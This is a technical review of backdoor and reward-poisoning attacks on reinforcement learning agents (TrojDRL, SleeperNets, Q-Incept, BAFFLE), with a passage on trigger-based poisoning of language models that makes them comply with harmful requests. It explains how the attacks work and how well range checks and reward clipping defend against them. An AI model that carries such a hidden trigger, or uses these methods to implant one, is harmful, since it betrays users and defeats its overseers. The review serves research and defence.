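One likely reason is the number of updates that include poisoned steps. If the experiments kept the published batch size, 80 million steps make 500,000 updates. A block of 20,000 consecutive poisoned steps would then fill only 125 updates, while the same number spread evenly would reach 20,000 updates, or one in every 25. A solid block also makes it harder for the network to learn the difference between triggered and clean screens, so it could learn to favour the target action even without the trigger.

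The timing of the poisoning probably matters too. If it happens at the start of training, the agent can barely play, and it can lose what it learned during the nearly 80 million clean steps that follow. If it happens at the end, the network has already settled. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied four backdoor attacks, including TrojDRL, on nine simulated control tasks. They argue that a backdoor is harder to implant in a trained agent because it has to compete with weights that already serve the normal task.

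Language models show a similar pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model so that a trigger phrase would make it comply with harmful requests. Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly through training. Examples placed at the start mostly failed, and further clean training eventually wiped out the backdoor. Examples at the end worked if there were enough of them and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant, but failed if the rate shrank during training. The resemblance supports this account of the Breakout failures but doesn't prove it, because these models, unlike a game-playing agent, did not generate their own training data.

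In the fourth variant, Kiourti and colleagues poisoned a million states, or 1.25% of the total, and the agent failed to learn Breakout at all. A user would never deploy such an agent, so an attacker must poison few enough states that the agent still plays normally. Kiourti and colleagues warn that even rates up to about 1% can damage normal play.

A rough calculation suggests why. A competent agent earns a real reward perhaps once every 20 steps, since about 20 states pass between paddle hits. Poisoning a million states adds a false reward every 80 steps, or about one for every four real ones. Poisoning 20,000 states adds about one for every 200. The proportion of false rewards is higher early in training, when the agent seldom hits a brick. Because Clemente and colleagues used five-step estimates, each false reward can also distort the value the agent assigns to up to four earlier moves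 that it made on clean screens.

The last variant rewarded the target action with +1 but did not punish the other actions with −1. It also failed, and Kiourti and colleagues conclude that the −1 is critical. They do not specify what reward the other actions received instead, and the explanation for the failure depends on that reward.

One possibility is that the other actions kept the game's own reward, which is usually 0. In the one-step example, the triggered state would then have a value of 0.25, the target action an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. The target action would still have the highest advantage, but with half the margin. The example doesn't predict failure in this case, so the cause would have to be something it leaves out, such as training noise or the bricks the agent misses later because of a bad move. The other possibility is that the attacker forced the target action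 on every poisoned step. The critic would then be trained only on rewards of +1 after the trigger and would learn to predict them, so the advantage would shrink towards zero. The agent would get no evidence that the other actions were worse. This second possibility better fits Kiourti and colleagues' argument about high-valued states.

### Why such a small share is enough

The argument about advantages explains which way a poisoned step pushes the policy, but not why 20,000 such steps among 80 million have a lasting effect. Kiourti and colleagues present the low rate as an experimental result and hope to lower it further. The explanation has to come from later research, much of it on other kinds of network.

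A few poisoned steps can teach the backdoor partly because the grey square never appears in ordinary play. These steps are a tiny share of the training data, but they are the only ones that include the square, so the agent never learns that another response to it would be better.

The response is also very simple, because it depends only on whether the square is there, whereas playing Breakout well means judging the ball's speed and direction. Image classifiers usually learn such rules quickly. For all nine attacks tested in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the network's error on backdoored pictures fell much faster in the first few rounds of training than its error on clean ones. *BackdoorBench* (2024) suggests this is because poisoned pictures all push the network towards the same answer, while clean pictures push it towards many different ones. It also found that with the BadNets attack,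 the network sometimes learned the poisoned pictures more slowly than the clean ones, although it learned them well in the end.

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Ma and colleagues, who examined how much learning in one state disturbs behaviour in another. Let $g_c$ be the gradient for a clean state, the direction in which the weights move to change the agent's behaviour there, and $g_t$ the gradient for a triggered state. An update of size $\alpha$ along $g_c$ changes the behaviour in the triggered state by approximately

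$$\alpha \, g_t \cdot g_c$$

If the two directions are at right angles, the product is zero and clean training does not weaken the backdoor. Ma and colleagues compared one triggered state with the other states in a set of 64, a case they describe as typical, and found products close to zero. They also found that the backdoor relied on a small number of weights that had grown unusually large. The neurons most involved in the backdoor tended to matter little for the normal task.

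This seems to conflict with the failure of early poisoning on Breakout. If clean training hardly changes a backdoor, 20,000 poisoned steps at the start should have been enough. But a product close to zero can still add up over hundreds of thousands of updates, and the network's internal features change as the agent improves. Ma and colleagues describe the backdoor's few weights as more fragile than the many that support normal play. A plausible explanation is that the backdoor fades slowly and evenly spaced poison renews it before it is gone, though Kiourti and colleagues did not test this.

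The figure of 0.025% also makes the attack sound smaller than it is. In Clemente and colleagues' set-up, each step lasts four frames. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, 80 million steps come to about 62 days of continuous play, and the 20,000 poisoned steps to about 22 minutes, which is a long time to practise one response to one grey square. If the poisoned steps are spread evenly, they also appear in about 4% of the updates.

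Other attacks have succeeded with far fewer than 20,000 poisoned examples. Some of those in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* needed only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures, though a classifier normally goes over the same pictures many times, while TrojDRL's agent learns from each step once. Souly and colleagues trained language models of different sizes from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, so the number of poisoned documents, rather than their percentage, predicted success for these models.

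It is unclear whether the same is true of reinforcement learning agents. Kiourti and colleagues trained for 80 million steps every time, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned steps from the effect of their share. If the number matters and the share does not, training an agent for twice as long would halve the poisoning rate without making the attack harder. In either case, a low poisoning rate should give a defender little reassurance.

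### How far the result extends

Kiourti and colleagues tested one actor-critic algorithm on Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions. Later experiments suggest the attack also works in similar conditions, but not reliably in different ones.

In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues repeated the weak version of the attack on agents trained with PPO. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a poisoning rate of 0.03%, the agents took the target action 98.5% of the time on Breakout and 88.2% on Q\*bert. Their 2026 paper gives the same two success rates but puts the poisoning rate at 0.3%, so it is uncertain which poisoning rate produced them. That paper also reports success rates of 95.7% on Frogger and 98.6% on Pacman.

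The attack worked less well outside Atari, even when the agent had few actions to choose from. In a simulated highway-merging task, Rathbun and colleagues got a success rate of just 57.2%, although they used much larger false rewards than in the Atari games.

Continuous movement makes the attack even harder, because there is no list of actions to pick a target from. The preprint predicted that such agents would be vulnerable too but did not test any. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL to simulated robots, the attack missed the target action most of the time in two of three tasks. It also worsened the agents' normal behaviour, with benign return in those two tasks falling to about 35% and 47% of an unpoisoned agent's.

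Atari games also suit this kind of trigger unusually well. The corner of the screen looks the same from one moment to the next, and the grey square is identical every time it appears. A robot's camera would see the same object from different distances and angles and in different light, so the network would have to learn a more complicated rule than the one it learned here from 20,000 steps.

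## Why long-term consequences defeat fixed poisoned rewards

TrojDRL uses the same false rewards in every game and every triggered state, but the later rewards an agent could lose by taking the target action vary. In Breakout, the agent usually loses little reward by moving the paddle the wrong way, because it has time to correct the mistake before the ball comes down. But a wrong lane change on a highway can end the episode, and a fixed bonus may be too small to make up for the lost rewards.

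### A bonus of 1 against a future worth 9

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the problem in a task with a single decision. The agent has two actions. The ordinary one leads to a state where the agent collects a reward of 1 on every later step, without end. The target action ends the episode immediately and earns nothing. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the ordinary action is worth

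$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Suppose an attacker puts the trigger on the starting state but can only use rewards that the task might give, between 0 and 1. The best they can do is give 1 for the target action and 0 for the ordinary one. The target action is then worth 1, but the ordinary action is still worth 9, since its rewards all come on later steps that the attacker has not changed. An agent that learns the task properly will therefore still choose the ordinary action. This holds for any discount factor above one half.

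TrojDRL's strong attacker can also force the agent to take the target action during training. Rathbun and colleagues point out that this changes neither value, because the agent tries the target action more often but gets the same reward of 1 and the same abrupt end each time.

Larger false rewards would make the attack work in this task. With rewards of $+c$ and $-c$, the target action is worth $c$ and the ordinary action is worth $9 - c$, so any $c$ above 4.5 is enough. If $\gamma = 0.99$ instead, the ordinary action's future is worth 99, and $c$ has to exceed 49.5. The reward the attacker needs grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even though the task's own reward never exceeds 1 on any step.

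### No fixed bonus suits every task

In the 2024 SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues proved that no bonus fixed in advance works in every task. In their first counterexample, the target action earns the bonus $c$ once and nothing more. The ordinary action earns $-c$ once, then $c$ on every later step. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later rewards are worth $9c$, so the ordinary action is worth $8c$ in total and the target action only $c$. The same construction works for any $c$, so a larger bonus would also be too small in some task.

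A fixed bonus can also spoil the agent's behaviour when no trigger is present. The second counterexample has a fast route and a slow route to a finish, where the agent receives a reward of $c$. The slow route passes through one extra state. Discounting leads an honestly trained agent to take the fast route. In the tampered task, however, each state along the way has a probability $\beta$ of carrying the trigger, and an agent that has learned the target action collects $+c$ each time it sees one. The extra state is an extra chance of a bonus:

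$$\text{fast} = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c \qquad \text{slow} = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c$$

The slow route is better whenever $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the trigger on 2% of states, the slow route is worth about $1.01c$ and the fast route about $1.00c$. The agent then takes the slow route even on runs without a trigger, which lowers its benign return.

If the bonus is no larger than the reward for finishing, this would happen at TrojDRL's poisoning rate of 0.025% only with a discount factor above 0.99975. If the bonus is $k$ times as large as that reward, the condition becomes $k\beta > 1 - \gamma$, which is much easier to meet. An attacker who raises the bonus to overcome long-term consequences therefore risks damaging normal play.

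Rathbun and colleagues' 2024 experiments in a car-racing game show this trade-off. When they doubled TrojDRL's false reward, the attack's success rate rose from 18.1% to 73.0%, but the agent's benign return fell from 96.2% to 26.6% of an unpoisoned agent's. The success rate with the doubled reward varied widely between training runs.

### Rewards that adapt to expected return

SleeperNets replaces the fixed bonus with one that depends on the agent's expected future return. On a triggered step, the attacker starts with a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, then subtracts the discounted return that the agent can expect from the next state onwards. In the two-action task, the ordinary action gets a reward of −9, which cancels the 9 that follows and makes the action worth 0 overall. The target action has no later return to subtract, so it is worth 1. The attacker also adjusts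 the reward on the step before the trigger, so that the chance of meeting a trigger no longer makes one route worth more than another.

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about this scheme. In triggered states, a policy is optimal if and only if it always takes the target action. In all other states, a policy is optimal in the tampered task if and only if it is optimal in the original one. An agent that maximises its return would therefore learn both the backdoor and the normal task.

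The proofs assume that triggers never occur naturally, that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the attacker knows the agent's expected return. A real attacker has to estimate that return from the record of a finished episode, which is why SleeperNets needs outer-loop access. As with Daze, the theorems apply only to optimal policies, so the attack still had to be tested experimentally.

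Rathbun and colleagues trained PPO agents on six tasks: Breakout, Q\*bert, a racing game, steering a robot car around obstacles (Safety Car), Bitcoin trading, and changing lanes on a highway to let another vehicle join (Highway Merge). They compared SleeperNets with the weak version of TrojDRL and with BadRL, an attack that poisons the states where the target action would do the most harm. The table gives benign return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's, capped at 100%.

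| Task | SleeperNets: success | TrojDRL: success | BadRL: success | SleeperNets: return | TrojDRL: return | BadRL: return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
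| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% | 100% |

TrojDRL nearly matches SleeperNets on the two Atari games and on Bitcoin trading, where Rathbun and colleagues suggest the agent can reverse a bad trade the next day. TrojDRL does worst in Car Racing and Highway Merge, where one wrong turn can cause a spin or a crash. BadRL fails almost completely in Highway Merge. It picks the states where the target action does the most harm, which are also the states where a fixed bonus is least likely to be enough. The researchers add that Highway Merge has few such states, so BadRL seldom poisons anything there.

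Adapting to expected return explains only part of the difference between the attacks. When Rathbun and colleagues ran SleeperNets without subtracting the expected return on triggered steps, its success rate in Car Racing fell from 100% to about 22%, as the theory predicts. But in Highway Merge it still reached 100%, while TrojDRL reached 57.2% with false rewards of the same size. The researchers attribute that advantage to outer-loop access. The figures in the table are each attack's best results from several settings, averaged over only three training runs.

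In all six tasks used to test SleeperNets, the agent chose from a list of actions, although the paper's title calls the attack universal. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted it to continuous movement in 2026, it failed on the three MuJoCo tasks. In simulations of their two robot tasks, it succeeded 99.8% of the time in the intersection task but cut benign return by a third. With the ball-carrying robot, it succeeded 74.5% of the time, and the results varied greatly between runs.

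### Rejecting impossible rewards

The reward of −9 in the two-action task would also expose the attack, because the task's own rewards are never below 0. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues acknowledged that SleeperNets' false rewards can grow arbitrarily large and that a user could scan for outliers. Their 2025 paper gives a simple way to do this, which is to treat any reward below the task's minimum or above its maximum as adversarial. This rule raises no false alarms, since the task's own rewards cannot fall outside that range, and it does not affect the agent's performance. In Q\*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, the older attacks produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5.

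A user can also clip rewards, which means moving any outside the range to the nearest permitted value. Many reinforcement learning programs already clip or rescale rewards, so some users have this protection without intending it. Clipping turns SleeperNets' −9 into 0, and the agent again chooses between 9 and 1.

In earlier work on reward poisoning without triggers, Zhang and colleagues proved that the attack is impossible if the attacker can change each reward only by less than a certain amount. They also found that, under mild conditions, attacks that adapt to the agent's learning need a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, whereas attacks that ignore the agent's progress need exponentially many.

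Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who want to impose a whole policy on an agent. Changing the rewards is enough if they are unbounded. If they are bounded, changing only rewards or only actions does not guarantee success, but changing both does.

The 2025 attack, Q-Incept, also goes beyond changing rewards by falsifying the stored record of which actions the agent took. This lets it implant a backdoor while keeping every reward within the task's range. Rathbun and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the attack has the same two guarantees as SleeperNets. They then compared Q-Incept with SleeperNets and TrojDRL in seven tasks, limiting all three attacks to the range of honest rewards seen so far. In one of the tasks, CAGE-2, the agent defends a simulated computer network.

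| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The limits greatly weakened the older attacks in most tasks. In the 2026 experiments, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time on all four Atari games when its rewards were unlimited. Its success rate fell even further in Highway Merge, from 100% in 2024 at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 1.5% under the limits at a rate twenty times higher. The exception was Breakout, where all three attacks succeeded at least 99.3% of the time, so a range limit gives a Breakout agent almost no protection.

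More poisoning did not always help the older attacks. On Frogger, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.3% cut the attack success rate of SleeperNets from 45.9% to zero and that of TrojDRL from 44.0% to 4.4%. This is probably because the target action remains the worse choice despite the bonus, so more practice with the trigger helps the agent learn to avoid it. That can't be the full explanation, because the higher poisoning rate improved both attacks on Q\*bert.

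Q-Incept's benign returns were mostly similar to or better than those of the other attacks. The attack needed falsified actions, and its success rate on CAGE-2 dropped below 5% when Rathbun and colleagues left the recorded actions unchanged. A user cannot detect the attack by checking the range of the rewards, but could in principle do so by comparing the stored record with what happened in the game. Q-Incept slowed training on Q\*bert by about 30% compared with SleeperNets, because it trains a network of its own alongside the agent's. The researchers think this extra computation might be noticeable, although an attacker could probably reduce the delay.

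### Did TrojDRL stay within the range?

Rathbun and colleagues list TrojDRL among the attacks that ignore the limits on rewards, although Kiourti and colleagues kept its false rewards within what they call the normal range. Kiourti and colleagues mean a normalised scale from −1 to +1, whereas Rathbun and colleagues mean the rewards that a particular game actually gives. A reward of −1 is therefore within the normalised scale but impossible in Q\*bert.

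Rathbun and colleagues also treat TrojDRL as a general method with false rewards of $+c$ and $-c$, for any $c$ the attacker chooses. The attack that Kiourti and colleagues built uses only +1 and −1 as false rewards, so it cannot have produced the rewards of +6 and −5 in Q\*bert.

A defender who limits rewards has to choose the right range for the same reason. Limiting them to between −1 and +1 would leave all of TrojDRL's original rewards unchanged. Limiting them to the range of the game's own rewards would turn each −1 into 0 and halve the gap between the reward for the target action and the reward for the others.

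That smaller gap was still enough on Breakout, where TrojDRL succeeded 99.3% of the time under the limits. Kiourti and colleagues' earlier variant without the −1 failed on the same game, either because the other actions kept a reward of about 0 or because the attacker forced the target action on every poisoned step. The second explanation now looks more likely, since a reward of 0 for the other actions did not prevent success in 2025. But the 2025 experiment used PPO instead of a variant of A3C and poisoned four times the share of steps, so it does not settle the question.

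### Why some tasks resist

When rewards are limited, attacks mostly succeed more often on tasks where a single wrong action does less harm. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Breakout is the easiest task to poison because the player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. They give a similar reason for Safety Car, where the robot accelerates so weakly that one burst changes little. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can end the attempt immediately, so the target action is harder to teach, although Q-Incept still succeeded.

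Highway Merge was the most resistant task. Q-Incept's success rate was 53.0% when it poisoned 7.5% of the steps and 61.6% when it poisoned 10%, with large differences between training runs. Rathbun and colleagues give three likely reasons. The task has only positive rewards, so an attacker who stays within that range cannot punish the agent for ignoring the target action. Episodes end as soon as the car crashes, so an agent that takes the target action can lose all its later rewards. Agents also learn the task very quickly, which leaves the attacker little time.

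A further experiment supports the last reason. Q-Incept has to learn which actions are valuable while the agent is training, and training in Highway Merge lasted only 100,000 steps, against 3 to 40 million in the other tasks. With value estimates trained in advance, the attacker's average success rate rose to 93.4%. Much of the task's resistance may therefore come from the short training run, and an attacker who already knew the task well could overcome it.

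The researchers are less sure about CAGE-2. They suspect that its large number of actions makes the attack harder, and that the target action, doing nothing, is a poor choice in every state of the task. The poisoning rate also made a great difference:

| Share of steps poisoned in CAGE-2 | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | about 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
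| 1.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 98.6% | 1.9% | 5.1% |

CAGE-2 resisted the older attacks at every poisoning rate but resisted Q-Incept only when poisoning was rare. Testing at a single rate can therefore make a task look safer than it is.

Rathbun and colleagues conclude from Highway Merge that the design of a task might limit backdoors. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) formalise this idea for reward poisoning without triggers. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features describing each state and action. The attacker wants the agent to follow a particular policy.

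Under the theorem, an attacker can succeed while tampering less and less as training goes on if a suitable set of false rewards exists. These rewards must be bounded, linear in the same features, and equal to the true rewards whenever the agent follows the target policy. They must also make the target policy better than every alternative, by a fixed margin, in each state it visits. If no such rewards exist, no attack of this kind can succeed with so little tampering, even against a standard learning algorithm with no special defence. Such rewards may not exist because changing the reward for one action also changes the rewards for actions with similar features, which can make it impossible to favour the target policy over every alternative.

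Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. For each task, they used 100 approximations that the condition classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attack achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. However, the same task could fall into either category, depending on which approximation the training produced, so the researchers warn that the result may not hold for the original, non-linear task. Users therefore can't yet rely on the condition to certify an ordinary deep reinforcement learning task as safe.

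Robustness in this sense also applies to only one target policy, so an attacker with a different target might succeed in the same task. The theorems about SleeperNets and Q-Incept cover only targeted backdoors. They define success as the probability of one chosen action, and their proofs depend on making that action the best one in every triggered state. An untargeted attacker has no such action to reward, so neither these guarantees nor the success rates above apply to untargeted backdoors.

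## What makes a backdoor untargeted, and how much harm it does

Kiourti and colleagues built an untargeted version of TrojDRL alongside the targeted one. They illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that steers at random. Other researchers have since used "untargeted" to mean that the agent takes the worst action available instead of a random one.

### Random play and playing to lose

Let $\tilde{s}$ be a state that contains the trigger. A backdoor is targeted if the attacker fixes one action $a^+$ in advance and the agent takes it in every triggered state:

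$$\pi(a^+ \mid \tilde{s}) \approx 1$$

A backdoor is untargeted if its trigger lowers the agent's return without making the agent consistently choose one particular action. The triggered agent can behave in more than one way. In TrojDRL's untargeted attack, it chooses almost at random, so each of its $n$ actions has a probability near $1/n$.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, also call their attack untargeted, but their agent plays to lose. They want it to copy a normal policy $\pi_n$ in clean states and a losing policy $\pi_w$, which collects as little return as possible, in triggered ones:

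$$\min_{\pi} \; \sum_s D\big(\pi(s), \pi_n(s)\big) + \sum_s D\big(\pi(s+\delta), \pi_w(s)\big)$$

Here $s+\delta$ is the state $s$ with the trigger added, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are.

The earlier Breakout example shows the difference. When the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, moving left is worth 8 and each of the other three actions is worth 4. Suppose that when the ball is falling to the right, moving right is worth 8 and each of the others is worth 4.

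| Response to the trigger | Ball falling to the left | Ball falling to the right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always move left (targeted) | 8 | 4 |
| Choose at random (untargeted) | 5 | 5 |
| Take a worst action (untargeted) | 4 | 4 |

The targeted response does no harm on one side and the most harm possible on the other. Random play does some harm on both sides, and playing to lose does the most harm possible on both.

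*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides backdoors differently, into action-level backdoors, which tie a trigger to one action, and policy-level backdoors, which tie it to a whole policy. It puts TrojDRL in the first group and BAFFLE in the second, but does not say where TrojDRL's untargeted version belongs. *BehaviorGuard*, by Yu and colleagues, defines every backdoor as a shift towards some target behaviour, which for an untargeted backdoor would be random or losing play. "Untargeted" therefore means that the attacker has no target action, though they may still have a precise plan.

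### Hard cases

Suppose a trigger makes the Breakout agent stand still, so that it misses nearly every ball. This backdoor is targeted, however much harm it does, because the agent always responds to the trigger with the same action.

A backdoor with a different bad action for each state, such as BAFFLE's, is untargeted even if an attacker could predict every one of those actions. For example, making a walking robot fall might require moving one joint in one posture and a different joint in another.

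Yang and colleagues' grid-crossing agent is harder to classify. When the trigger appears, the agent goes to the attacker's destination, using whatever moves the map requires. The backdoor is untargeted under the definition above, because it fixes no single action and makes the user's task fail. But the attacker has a definite goal, so "policy-level" is a better description.

A trigger may also work in only some states. In their preprint, Kiourti and colleagues call a classifier's backdoor "partial" if the trigger corrupts only some of the output labels, and "intra-label partial" if it corrupts only some of the inputs with a given label. They raise these as open problems for defenders and do not test them. A sensible rule for agents is to consider only the states where the trigger has an effect, and to call the backdoor targeted if the agent takes the same attacker-chosen action in all of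 them. A success rate averaged over every triggered state would be misleading for such a backdoor, because it could be low even if the trigger worked in the states that decide the game.

Backdoors in image classifiers vary in similar ways. A trigger can make the classifier give every picture the same wrong label. It can also give each class its own wrong label, such as 4 for 3s and 5 for 4s, which resembles BAFFLE. Or it can make the labels unpredictable, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment with randomly mislabelled traffic signs, which resembles TrojDRL's untargeted version.

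The comparison with a classifier is limited, because a classifier's mistakes don't affect one another and a wrong label is always a mistake. A random move in Breakout is the right one a quarter of the time, often makes no difference, and may leave time for a correction. But if the trigger stays on the screen, the bad moves add up. The harm to an agent therefore has to be measured over many steps, not just by counting errors as for a classifier.

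### Why equal rewards lead to random play

On each poisoned step of the untargeted attack, the attacker replaces the agent's action with one drawn uniformly at random and always gives it a reward of +1. Kiourti and colleagues explain that the high reward makes the average action look good in triggered states, so the policy learns to pick actions almost randomly.

Equal advantages are not enough to produce this result, since an advantage of zero leaves the policy as it was. The attack also needs the random actions, and it needs a critic that has not yet learned to expect the reward. The one-step example from the targeted attack shows how these work together. The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the critic's estimate for the triggered state is $V$, the average update changes the score of action $a$ in proportion to

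$$(1 - V)\left(\frac{1}{n} - \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\right)$$

The first factor is the advantage, which is the same for every action because every action earns +1. The second is how often the attacker plays the action relative to how often the agent would have chosen it.

Suppose the agent would move left 70% of the time and take each of the other three actions 10% of the time, and the critic's estimate is 0. The update pushes the score for moving left down by 0.45 and the score for each other action up by 0.15. This continues until all four actions have a probability of 25% or the critic's estimate reaches 1.

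If the agent chose its own actions, it would collect the reward for moving left 70% of the time, and the average push would be zero. Any push towards randomness would have to come from elsewhere, such as the small bonus for varied play that Mnih and colleagues included in A3C. Kiourti and colleagues list an untargeted attack for the weak attacker, who cannot replace actions, but their published procedure replaces actions in every untargeted attack. They also report only one set of untargeted results, so their experiments do not establish that a weak attacker can implant this backdoor.

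Untargeted attacks have another weakness in a full game, where the value of an action also includes what follows it:

$$Q(\tilde{s}, a) = 1 + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big]$$

The false reward of 1 is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the advantage. Saving the ball is still the best action on a triggered screen, so an agent that learned the poisoned game perfectly would ignore the trigger. The untargeted attack therefore relies on imperfect learning, whereas a targeted one can make its target action the best choice.

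This may be one reason why the untargeted attack needs more poisoned data. Kiourti and colleagues had to poison between 80,000 and 320,000 of the 80 million training states, depending on the game, compared with 20,000 for the targeted attacks. That is 4 to 16 times as many, though still at most 0.4% of the training states.

The number of actions may be another reason. In Crazy Climber, the attacker poisoned 80,000 states and spread them over nine actions, so the agent received the false reward about 8,900 times for each action. The strong targeted attack forces its one target action a similar number of times, about 10,000.

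### How quickly the agents fail

An untargeted backdoor has no attack success rate, so Kiourti and colleagues measured time to failure. They picked a random moment in a game, put the trigger on every screen from then on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. The table gives the mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Normal agent |
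|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 24 (15) | 27 (22) | 32 (22) | 822 (300) |
| Q\*bert | 34 (26) | 35 (19) | 68 (43) | 570 (202) |
| Seaquest | 33 (6) | 40 (4) | 124 (43) | 274 (128) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (94) | 140 (93) | 102 (88) | 221 (257) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (480) | 483 (450) | 446 (384) | 664 (479) |

They also recorded how many points the agent gained before it lost the life:

| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Normal agent |
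|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 250 (147) |
| Q\*bert | 70 (147) | 658 (1,176) | 965 (1,220) | 7,890 (2,770) |
| Seaquest | 10 (10) | 7 (10) | 32 (18) | 220 (111) |
| Space Invaders | 2 (3) | 13 (12) | 50 (47) | 161 (230) |
| Crazy Climber | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 13,870 (11,562) |

Kiourti and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks are as effective as targeted ones, meaning that the times to failure, the score gains or both are similar. The claim fits Breakout best. In the preprint, which reports times to failure only for Breakout, the untargeted agent failed slightly sooner than the targeted ones, after 20 states compared with 24 and 26. But Breakout is a poor game for comparing attacks. The ball returns to the paddle roughly every 20 states, so all the backdoored agents miss one of the first few balls, and no attack could make an agent fail much sooner.

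The claim is weaker for the next two games. In Q\*bert, the untargeted agent lasts twice as long as the targeted ones. In Seaquest, it lasts three to four times as long as the targeted agents and nearly half as long as a normal agent. It also gains at least three times as many points as either targeted agent. The untargeted agent still fails badly in both games, gaining only about 12% of a normal agent's points in Q\*bert and 15% in Seaquest.

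In Space Invaders, the untargeted agent's time to failure falls between those of the two targeted agents, but it gains more points than either. The normal agent's results vary so much in this game that their standard deviation is larger than their mean.

In Crazy Climber, only the scores support the claim. All three backdoored agents last about two-thirds to three-quarters as long as a normal one, and the spread is again almost as large as the averages. But they gain no points, while the normal agent gains 13,870. Measuring only time to failure would miss most of this harm.

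The untargeted backdoor did severe harm in every game, but calling it "as effective" as a targeted one is too strong. The strong targeted attack had the shortest average time to failure in all five games and needed far fewer poisoned states. The paper doesn't report the number of test runs, so the smaller differences in the tables may be due to chance.

### BAFFLE: backdoors in recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of other agents' recorded behaviour, which is useful when practice is expensive or dangerous. Anyone who publishes or can alter the dataset is a potential attacker. Gong and colleagues showed that such an attacker can implant an untargeted backdoor without access to the environment or the training process.

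The attacker first trains a policy on the clean data to minimise the return instead of maximising it. The attacker then replaces some of the recorded steps with false ones that combine the trigger, this policy's action and a high reward. An agent trained on the altered dataset learns that these bad actions earn a high reward when the trigger is present.

The losing policy is necessary because the dataset usually comes from competent players, so even the lowest-rewarded actions in it may not be especially bad. Lowering the rewards of good actions would not be enough, because it would discourage those actions without teaching the agent the worst ones.

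Recorded data also makes it easier to learn how to lose, because it already covers many of the positions a robot can fail from. A robot that practised losing by trial and error would fall over immediately and never learn how to fail from other positions.

Gong and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated robots (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D) and a driving task, Carla-Lane, in which a car must stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles. They poisoned 10% of each dataset and trained 36 agents using nine offline algorithms, including behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and several actor-critic methods.

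The losses in the table are averages over the nine algorithms. The second column compares poisoned agents with clean ones. The other two compare each poisoned agent's play with and without the trigger, on a scale where a 100% loss means playing as badly as the losing policy.

| Task | Loss without the trigger | Loss with 20 triggered steps in a row | Loss with about 20 triggered steps spread out |
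|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| Walker2D | 3.0% | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | 47.4% | 20.1% |

Twenty steps are only 2% of a robot episode and about 10% of a typical driving episode. Showing the trigger for twenty steps in a row did far more damage than spreading those steps out, probably because an agent can often recover from one bad action but not from twenty in a row. The trigger itself did little harm to clean agents. When Gong and colleagues showed it to them every 20 steps, the agents' performance fell by 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for poisoned agents under the same conditions.

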